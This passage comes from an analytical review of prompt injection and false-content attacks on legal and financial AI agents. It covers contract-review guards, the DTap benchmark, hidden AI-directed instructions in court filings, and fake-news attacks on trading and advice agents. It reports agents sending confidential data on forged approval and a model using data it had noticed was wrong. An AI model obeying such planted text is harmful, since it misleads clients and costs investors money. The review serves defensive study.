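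To find out why, Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences that varied the purpose of an instruction separately from its wording. Adding a stock phrase from chatbot attacks raised Prompt Guard 2's average score by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding a standard contractual opening barely changed it. Seven of the eleven guards gave an instruction a lower score when it openly addressed an AI system, although contracts seldom have a good reason to address one. Most guards could hardly distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones in the same style.

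A prompted Claude model did much better because it could consider what an instruction was meant to do. Opus alone is expensive, so the researchers had Haiku screen every contract and sent only the ones it flagged to Opus. Together they caught 90% of the instructions with no false alarms on the private contracts, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus on every contract.

### Claims of authority in a contract

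The three templates without instructions are more relevant to attacks that make a model treat false claims as true. In these templates, the attacker claims that lawyers for both sides have already approved the terms in question, or that those terms are in a separate letter and outside the review. Heimann and colleagues expect a sophisticated opponent to use this kind of template. It resembles the invented endorsements in AuthChain, except that the supposed authority is the reader's own lawyer.

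The abstract's statement that every guard scored zero on these claims is very nearly right. Excluding two guards that flag everything, only one guard flagged any of the three claims in isolation, and inside contracts it flagged them no more often than harmless text. A better threshold wouldn't help, because guards detect instructions and these texts contain none. The Claude models caught some of the claims, and Haiku caught more than Opus, which used a stricter definition of manipulation.

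An operator can't simply delete such sentences, because they may be true. Lawyers do approve terms in advance, and companies do put terms in side letters. The operator can check whether this has happened by asking the lawyer or requesting the letter.

The study did not test bare false assertions, which are false statements in the contract with no claim of authority and no instruction. Heimann and colleagues recommend checking each answer against the passage it cites. This would catch a model that misread the contract, but it works less well if the attacker wrote the cited passage. For example, if the model cites a planted clause that denies the contract contains any service commitments, the answer matches its source, and only a search for contradicting clauses would expose the error.

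Even then, the contradiction might not be an error. One clause of a contract can override another, so a clause denying any remedy for poor service may remove the remedy that another clause grants. The model would then be right to report that no remedy exists, and the client would need to know before she signs that the two clauses conflict.

The experiment measured whether detectors noticed the inserted text, not how often the text would cause a contract-review model to give a wrong answer. A detection rate of zero therefore does not imply an attack success rate of 100%, because the reviewing model might reject some claims that every detector missed.

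### Legal tasks on the DecodingTrust platform

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, measured what agents do under attack. They simulated more than 50 services, such as Gmail and Slack, and gave agents tasks in fourteen fields, including law. In an indirect attack, the user makes an honest request and a third party places malicious material where the agent will come across it. An attack counts as successful only if the simulated system shows that the agent fully carried out the attacker's aim.

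The table gives the success rate of indirect attacks, in percent, and the share of legal tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent software | Model | Legal attacks | Attacks in all fields | Legal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 90.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 66.2 | 46.7 | 85.7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 30.9 | 28.5 | 9.7 |
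| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6 | 25.2 | 79.9 |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3 | 55.7 | 87.1 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 17.7 | 93.1 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 35.6 | 90.9 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.6 | 41.7 | 92.6 |

All eight agents had a higher attack success rate in law than across all fields together, though the difference was under 3 percentage points for three of them. GPT-OSS-120B could complete fewer than one in ten legal tasks and probably also lacked the ability to complete some of the attacker's tasks, so its low rate is not good evidence that it resists attacks.

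The software around the model often affected how well attacks worked in other fields, but it had little effect in law. Across all fields, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 11 percentage points less often in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's software. In law, the gap was about one point.

The rates in the table show how often attacks that succeeded against one agent also succeed against others, not how often a first attempt would work. An automated attacker refined each attack for up to ten rounds against a surrogate agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and the benchmark includes only attacks that succeeded there. The GPT models may do worse partly because they resemble the surrogate.

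The legal figures also combine several attack routes. Some attacks used documents or messages, as an opponent would. Others altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, or its skills, which are packaged instructions it loads for particular jobs. Across all fields, documents and messages were generally the weakest route. With GPT-5.4, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 83% for altered skills. An opponent who can only send documents might therefore have a considerably lower success rate than the legal column shows.

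Most of these attacks inject instructions rather than false statements of law. In an example from another field that comes closer to a false claim, the attacker planted a fabricated email thread implying that the user had approved a data transfer, and the agent inferred consent and sent confidential data. Forged approval would work well in a law firm's files, because a lawyer's authority to act often depends on a client's email.

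### Three prompt injections outside the benchmarks

The best-known incidents involving legal AI are also prompt injections. Lawyers at Jones Walker compare three of them in an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary.

In December 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the earliest of these attacks on Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research platform vLex. The researchers hid text in a document and disguised it as a witness quotation. When a user asked Vincent to extract the document's quotations, it reproduced the planted text, and a fake vLex login page appeared over the chat. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker.

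vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it. The potential harm was stolen passwords and not wrong legal advice, and it arose because the platform displayed whatever its model produced.

In the second incident, two lawyers hid white text in a petition to a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, instructing any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, explains that Brazilian labour courts use a system called Galileu to help judges and staff draft rulings. According to the Jones Walker article, Galileu detected the hidden text and kept it from reaching the model. The court reported the lawyers to the bar and fined them about R$84,000 (US$16,000), a tenth of the sum at stake. Alcântara (2026), in *PROMPT INJECTION EM DOCUMENTOS JUDICIAIS*, dates the ruling to 13 May 2026 and calls it the country's first judicial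 precedent on prompt injection.

Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the wording suits an opposing lawyer's drafting tool at least as well as the court's software, which commentators describe as the target. The defendant never answered the claim, according to OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, and the court partly upheld it. The worker therefore gained nothing from her lawyers' trick that an honest petition would not have won her.

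The third is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in Connecticut. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, hid instructions in tiny white type in a July 2026 motion, telling any AI that read it to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space in the filings. Elliott kept hiding messages, including a joke about a cartoon, after the court discovered the first ones. He told Koebler that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems.

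Judge Walter Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy, and on 6 August he took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* summarises his reasoning. He found no American authority that directly addressed the issue and cited the Brazilian decision. He compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court that the other side can't see or answer, and held that the attempt was punishable whether or not any AI read it.

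The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, but Spader acknowledged using AI-assisted tools while preparing the decision and checking their work, according to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*. If such a tool read a party's filings, it could also read the hidden text.

Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, ran one small test of whether Elliott's text would have worked, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. A single trial can't show what caused the ruling, since the motion might have lost without the hidden text, and a model's account of what it noticed is not reliable evidence.

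The Brazilian and Connecticut cases show that litigants have tried prompt injection in real proceedings. They don't show how often it happens, because both attempts were crude and a better one might never be discovered. They also provide little evidence about false claims. Hidden white text is plainly improper, and software can remove it by comparing the displayed page with the text in the file. A misleading statement in ordinary black type would pass that comparison, and courts are used to such statements from advocates.

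### How an invented case reached Westlaw and Lexis

A false authority has entered the main American legal databases at least once, by accident. In 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited several cases that an AI system had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. On 22 June, Judge Castel sanctioned them in an opinion that named the invented cases and attached a copy of *Varghese*, with a watermark forbidding citation.

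UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis then imported the full text of the fake case *Varghese* along with the opinion and added links to its citations, which led to further fake cases. Within a few days, both publishers replaced the text with an image of the case and added disclaimers.

If a RAG system had indexed the opinion during those days, the document's provenance would have looked excellent. A federal judge had issued it, the court had published it, and an established database supplied it. A signature check can confirm all of this without showing that the attached case was invented. A system that split the opinion into chunks could have separated paragraphs of *Varghese* from the judge's explanation. If it read only the main text, it could have lost the watermark too.

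The damage seems to have been slight. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer for using invented cases. But courts have had to discuss many other fabrications. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions that mention suspected AI fabrications, and Westlaw had them on 797.

Both databases place the warning near the top of the decision, where a person will see it, but a retriever may return only a later passage that cites the invented case. An operator who builds on such a database should therefore copy the warning to every chunk of the decision. Lexis is also adding a warning symbol to its citator and blocking links from invented citations. Both publishers had occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation, so a link does not prove that a case is genuine, and a reader still has to compare the names and the text.

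UNC Law Library also notes that at least one judge has cited fake cases. This could do more harm than the appendix in *Mata*, because a judge who believes a case is real will not add a warning. An attacker could try to get a court to repeat an invented case by citing it, but both the opposing lawyer and the judge would have to miss it, and either could look it up.

An investigator would also struggle to prove that someone planted an invented case. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve documents. An invented authority in a brief is therefore much more likely to be a careless error than an attack.

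None of these incidents is a documented case of someone deliberately planting false law in a legal research corpus. *Varghese* got in by accident, and the vLex test was a demonstration by researchers. Elliott's motion comes closest, because he deliberately hid text in it and the court made the filing public. Koebler could download it from the court's website, and a research tool that indexes court filings could have done the same. But the hidden text was an instruction to agree with Elliott, not an invented case or a misstated rule.

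## 2025–2026: attacks on trading and financial advice agents

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in market value. Prices soon recovered, but anyone who sold during those minutes had sold at the lower price.

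In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) argue that trading agents make such a post more dangerous. In 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. These agents can read a false report and place an order before any person has seen either.

The facts a model learned in training offer little protection against these attacks. The model may have learned who runs a company and how much its share price usually moves, but it can't have learned this morning's price or a report published an hour ago. In the tribunal example, the model had at least learned a 30-day period that it could compare with the notice, but a report that a chief executive was arrested overnight contradicts nothing it learned, whether the report is true or false.

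### Five kinds of false content

Wang and Saxena built a small agent around GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. For each stock, the agent receives prices, technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices), its current position, its cash and a news feed. It replies with buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. The attacker can only post text in public and doesn't know which model or instructions the agent uses.

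The researchers wrote five texts for each of five kinds of false content and tested each text ten times on each of 15 US stocks.

| Kind of content | What the attacker posts | Decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A specific event, such as an executive's arrest | 79 |
| Fake indicators | An invented panel of technical signals | 65 |
| Fake agreement | One conclusion attributed to several sources | 62 |
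| Selected evidence | A few chosen facts, with a request to consider nothing else | 53 |
| Mood | A claim that opinion has shifted, without specific facts | 51 |

The average was 62%, and two of the false reports changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. With π for the agent's decision, m for the market data, x for the ordinary news, A for the attacker's text and R for the number of runs, the success rate is

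$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbb{1}\left[\pi^{(r)}(m,\,x\oplus A)\neq \pi(m,x)\right]$$

An attack counts as successful if it changes the action or the number of shares at all, whereas most earlier studies required the attacker's chosen answer. All 150 repeat runs without an attack gave the original decision, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. In a separate test with reports of 22 kinds of event, 87% of the changes went in the direction the attacker intended.

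These rates apply only when the post has already reached the agent. Wang and Saxena put each text directly into the news feed, so they did not measure how often an agent would pick up a stranger's post.

Fake indicators changed 91% of the agent's decisions when it would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. When it would have bought, the real indicators in the context already supported buying. Xie and colleagues had likewise found that a passage was less likely to change a model's answer when another passage supported the opposing answer.

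Success rates vary partly because of how success is measured. Bad news often can't change the decision of an agent that owns no shares and wasn't planning to buy any. Fake reports of good earnings succeeded 71% of the time and fake reports of bad earnings 22%, but this gap doesn't mean the agent found the bad news less believable.

### Did the instructions fail because they were instructions?

Wang and Saxena also tested prompt injections that told the agent to take on a new role, ignore its instructions, bypass its trading rules or misuse its tools. These changed only 14% of decisions. The agent had no tools, and excluding the tool-misuse injections raises the figure to 16%.

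They attribute this to the agent's fixed goal. An order to abandon the goal conflicts with it, while false news looks like the information the agent needs to pursue it. This is plausible, but resistance to injected orders can't be a general property of the model, because prompt injection succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-4o-mini on question-answering tasks in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues.

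The set-up also weakens the comparison, because in the main test the agent saw the attacker's text under a label that marked it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena later removed the label and placed 12 of the strongest false reports at the top of the feed, like ordinary headlines. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, for three stocks.

| Model | With the label | As an ordinary headline |
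|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 46 |

Claude appeared immune only because of how the researchers presented the text. They did not repeat the prompt injections without the label, so the 14% may also be too low.

The division between instructions and information is also unclear, because the "selected evidence" texts include an instruction to consider only the listed facts. These texts changed 53% of decisions, so an instruction may work well enough on a trading agent if it comes with believable market content.

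### Test dates and training cutoffs

Whether memory could have helped depends on when the test took place. Wang and Saxena identify the first day of their two-month window only as t₀ and give no training cutoffs for the models. But the stocks they tested include SanDisk, which returned to the stock market as a separate company in February 2025, after the October 2023 cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The false reports therefore concerned a period that those two models could not have learned about in training.

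For newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the window could fall before or after the training cutoff. If it fell before the cutoff, the model may have learned that no such arrest took place, and acting on the report would mean the document overrode its memory. But the model would first have had to work out the date, because the printed prompt template includes the stock's symbol and prices but not the date.

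A window before the cutoff would also cast doubt on any simulated profit, since a model might have learned in training how a share price moved afterwards. This problem shouldn't affect the study's profit figures, which come from the agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

### What the agent went by instead

Without a memory of the event, the agent relied heavily on wording. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a false report of an arrest succeeded 100% of the time, but this fell to 0% when they removed either its source or its words of urgency. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

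Wang and Saxena ran each variant five times on a single stock, so the evidence for this is thin. The text they count as the source also mentioned a trading halt, which is a factual claim about the market, so the claim changed somewhat along with the source. They also cite a study by Lu and Zhang in which the claimed publisher of a false article made no difference to event-forecasting systems.

The agent checked which company a report was about. Reports that named a different company from the one it was trading changed only 7% of its decisions, so the attacker has to write a separate post for each stock.

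Adding ordinary news to the feed did not help, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time with up to 240 extra headlines. But those headlines covered the market in general, and none contradicted the false report. Wang and Saxena leave a much better test, a denial from the company, to future work.

Larger models resisted some kinds of content but not others. The researchers replayed five of the strongest texts on five stocks with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The texts changed 44% of GPT-4o's decisions and 45% of GPT-5's, but the two models were vulnerable to different content. False reports succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4o and 43% on GPT-5, while fake indicators never succeeded on GPT-4o but succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-5. Wang and Saxena suggest that GPT-4o detected the conflict between the fake indicators and the real ones. That doesn't explain why GPT-5, a newer model that reasons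 before answering, did not.

### How much money the victims lost

To estimate losses, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. Each simulated account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false post made little difference to the final balance, so they also tested repeating the attack throughout the period.

A campaign of false bad news cost the victims $309 on average and $799 at worst. A campaign of false good news left them $1,309 better off on average. Most of that gain came from Micron stock, which rose during the period. Without it, the average gain was $590.

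The attacker controlled what the agent bought or sold, but whether the victim lost money depended on the market. Victims of false good news still took more risk than they had chosen. The largest peak-to-trough fall in their accounts was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average.

Each false post reporting good news led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000. An attacker could profit by trading ahead of such orders, but would need money and a brokerage account, which Wang and Saxena's attacker doesn't have. The simulation leaves out the effect of the agent's orders on the share price, and the experiment doesn't show a crash, despite the paper's title.

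Wang and Saxena also describe a study by Rizvani and colleagues in which one day of altered headlines reduced a simulated system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The headlines contained look-alike characters and hidden text, so part of the drop may have come from the software misreading the text.

### Smaller edits to genuine news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Bitcoin trading agent with falsehoods subtler than an invented arrest, which a person can easily check. Its program takes a genuine news item and changes a small detail, such as a figure, a date or the stated cause of a price movement. If a detector flags the result as misinformation, the program rewrites it in the style of a news report or an academic text. It discards items that no longer resemble the original.

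After each round, the program compares the agent's decisions with and without the altered news. It then chooses more often the kinds of change that worked. If h_s is the number of times that strategy s has changed a decision, the probability of choosing s next is

$$P(s)=\frac{1+\alpha h_s}{\sum_{s'}(1+\alpha h_{s'})}$$

where α determines how strongly past success counts.

Altered items made up 69% of the news that the agent retrieved, and 26.67% of its decisions changed. Wang and Saxena contrast this figure with their own results, noting that they wrote their texts once and used no feedback from the agent. But the two rates are not enough to determine which method is better, because the agents and assets differ, and Liu and colleagues required each altered item to stay close to a genuine one, while Wang and Saxena could invent any event.

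The AutoRedTrader attacker is much stronger in one respect, because he can also add text to the agent's own instructions that encourages a bias, such as overconfidence or fear of losses. The 26.67% is therefore not a rate for false news alone, and an attacker who could only publish news might do worse.

Liu and colleagues also gave the agent a structured summary of past prices so that it could check whether the news fitted the market, and they report that this made it more robust. The agent can use past prices to detect an altered claim about last month's trend, but not to disprove a report of something that happened overnight.

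### Retrieved but not believed

An agent may retrieve a false document without acting on it. This gap between retrieving and acting was especially wide in a 2026 student report from a reinforcement-learning course at Stanford University. The students studied an assistant that answers questions about a user's finances and keeps notes between conversations. They trained a small model to plant false notes, such as a correction to the user's monthly rent.

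The assistant retrieved the planted note in 96.5% of 600 episodes but gave the false value in only 53 (8.83% of the total). When retrieval succeeded, the attack worked at most about 9% of the time. The planted notes resemble false updates, which did far better in the trivia tests.

The assistant could compare the false facts with the user's profile, which it always received, and with part of the account records, which it received in about half of the episodes. The attack succeeded in 10.7% of episodes without those records and 6.8% with them. The success rate varied more with the type of fact, from 24% for false pay amounts to 0% for false subscription prices and budget goals.

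This is a course project with invented data and one small assistant model, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. About one in twenty planted notes also couldn't succeed because they stated the true value by mistake. The contrast with Wang and Saxena's false reports still makes sense, because a bank record can contradict a false rent payment, but their trading agent had no record that could contradict a reported arrest.

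### Unsuitable advice with good scores

A financial adviser has to match an investment's risk to the client, and what a model learned in training should help with this. Models have probably learned, for example, that Tesla's shares are riskier than those of Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested what advice agents do when their tools return data that contradicts what the model learned.

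The researchers replayed 23-turn conversations with 10 users on seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each conversation once with correct data and once with false data. The false data reversed each stock's risk score on the five-point scale (r became 6 − r), so Tesla went from 5, the riskiest, to 1. The researchers also changed the volatility figures and headlines to match, and added a very risky fund with a low risk score.

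With false data, between 65% and 93% of turns contained at least one product that was too risky for the user, depending on the model. The rate was already 46% to 78% with correct data, partly because the agents chose from only ten stocks and one unsuitable stock was enough for a turn to count. The false data therefore explains only part of the rate, but it made the unsuitable recommendations more severe in every model.

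The agents did not correct themselves over the 23 turns, and none openly questioned the data's reliability in the 1,563 turns with false data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversed risk scores in about five of its 230 turns but used them anyway, which is the study's clearest sign of a model following a document despite recognizing an error in it. In the other turns, it is hard to tell whether the models compared the scores with what they had learned in training.

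Correction was less likely in this test because the agents were designed to rely on current data from their tools, as operators want advice agents to do. The tools also returned false data at every turn, so the agents never received a correct score that might have exposed the earlier false ones.

Wu and colleagues also examined the activations of one model, Gemma 3, and found that they differed between reversed and randomly shuffled data. They take this as evidence that the model detected the manipulation without acting on it. But the two kinds of data contain different text, so the activations would probably differ somewhat even if the model had not detected that either was false.

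### Why the quality scores stayed steady

The usual measure of recommendations is how closely the agent's ranked list matches one drawn up by experts. Lists based on false data scored 0.99 to 1.25 times as high as those based on correct data. An operator who monitored only this score would see almost no fall in quality, and with some models a rise.

The reason is that the experts' grades were the same for every user. A risky stock such as Amazon had a similar grade to a safer one such as Verizon, so replacing one with the other barely changed the score. When Wu and colleagues gave no credit for products that were too risky for the user, the ratio fell to between 0.51 and 0.74, revealing most of what the usual score had missed.

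### The information channel and the memory channel

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways false data can affect advice. In the information channel, the agent reads the false data and bases its recommendation on it. In the memory channel, the false data first changes the agent's notes about the client, such as her goals and risk tolerance, and those notes then influence later advice. "Memory" here means these notes, not what the model learned in training.

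To separate the channels, the researchers picked out the turns on which the agent's notes were identical in the clean and the corrupted conversation. A difference in advice on such a turn can't come from the notes. Let D be the average difference between the two sets of recommendations over all turns, from 0 for the same list to 1 for completely different ones, and D_eq the average over turns with identical notes. The share that the information channel accounts for is then estimated as

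$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{eq}}}{D}$$

This share was at least 0.98 for the proprietary models. It is only an estimate, because the turns with identical notes may differ from the others in other ways. A more direct test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 agrees with it. When the data was false but the notes were clean, 94.8% of turns contained an unsuitable product, compared with 92.6% under the full attack.

The evidence for the memory channel is weaker than the paper suggests, because much of the apparent effect could be ordinary variation between runs. With corrupted notes and correct data, Claude's recommendations differed from the clean ones by 0.186, about half of the 0.384 under the full attack. But repeating clean conversations with models reached through an online service also produced differences of 0.174 to 0.230.

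The same doubt applies to Wu and colleagues' test with biased headlines and no false numbers. It produced a difference of 0.176, which is no larger than the difference between two clean runs, though they present it as a significant effect that no consistency check would catch.

Their test with small numerical changes is more worrying. When they moved each risk score by at most one point, the automatic checks did not detect the changes, and 93.9% of Claude's turns still contained an unsuitable product. A check against stored risk scores detected the full reversal every time. That kind of check suits risk scores because they change slowly, but breaking news has no stored record to check against.

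### Checking a report before a trade

An agent can compare a report with other evidence before it acts. Wang and Saxena tested three ways of dividing this work among several copies of a model, using eight stocks and one text of each kind. A single agent changed 75% of its decisions. The most successful arrangement reduced this rate to 9%. In that arrangement, three analysts separately assessed the company, its share price and the mood of the market, another model combined their assessments, and a trader made the decision. A simple chain, in which a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator who reported to the trader, reduced the rate to 28%.

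When the three analysts instead debated one another before the trader decided, the rate was 74%. Wang and Saxena suggest that the debate turned the false report into an apparent consensus, while the combined summary expressed doubt about it. Adding models therefore helped when one reviewed or combined the others' work for the trader, but not when they debated as equals.

It is unclear how the successful arrangement would respond to true news. Wang and Saxena report a false-alarm rate of about zero, but without an attack the arrangement traded only one of the eight stocks, as did the single agent. They did not test it with a genuine report of an arrest, which it would also ignore if it doubts every dramatic report from a single source.

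The three analysts also read the same news feed. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing separate feeds but did not test this. The benefit depends on how independent the feeds are. Suppose one feed carries a false report about a company on 1% of days. If a second feed has the same error rate and is independent, both will carry false reports on only 0.01% of days. If the second feed copies half of what the first publishes, the figure is about 0.5%. The "fake agreement" attack exploits the difference between independent and dependent sources by inventing several sources within one post.

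Waiting for a second source has a cost, because the price may move in the meantime. Let p be the probability that a report is true, g the extra gain from acting at once if it is, and l the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting before confirmation pays on average only if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,l$$

If the extra gain is 1% and the possible loss is 4%, the report must be more than 80% likely to be true to justify acting on it. Each false report that attackers publish lowers the average reliability of the feed, which makes that level harder to reach.

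For company announcements, an agent could instead require an official filing whose origin it can verify. This would keep it from acting on a stranger's post, but would also delay its response to accurate news that breaks elsewhere first. Developers could also limit the size of any trade based on an unconfirmed report, which doesn't require deciding whether the report is true. The agent might still act on a false report, but it couldn't commit most of the account at once.

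### Controls missing from published designs

In a separate review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. No paper described a system that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other sources. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, although one design, TradingAgents, takes more than 240 seconds to make a decision.

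Seven of the designs had released code, but none of it included a check outside the model that limited the size of a position or sold automatically after a set loss. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions can fail if an attacker misleads the model. But none of the seven releases could place real orders, so anyone who connects one to a broker has to write that part and could add the limits there. The ratings don't cover the commercial products that people now use to trade.

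To see what harm the missing controls might allow, Wang and Saxena gave a fake headline to three newer models: gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. All three sold their entire position. They did the same after reading a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. The models could have learned about that hoax in training, so this is a rare financial test where memory might have helped, if the prompt let them recognise the company.

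The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved like these models. A single fake headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large price movements did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the models did prevent the crash. The result depends on all the agents reading the same headline and selling everything at nearly the same time. Real agents may use different feeds and hold different stocks, which would weaken the effect.

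### No real loss traced so far

None of these studies traces a real loss to false content that a language-model agent read. Wang and Saxena ran their attacks on historical data with simulated money, Liu and colleagues used a simulated trading environment, and Wu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations with invented tool data. The losses after the Associated Press tweet and the Emulex press release were real, but both predate language-model trading agents.

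A real attack could be hard to recognise because a trade based on a false report looks much like any other bad trade in the account's history. The owner could trace the trade to the report only if she had kept a record of what the agent read before it placed the order.
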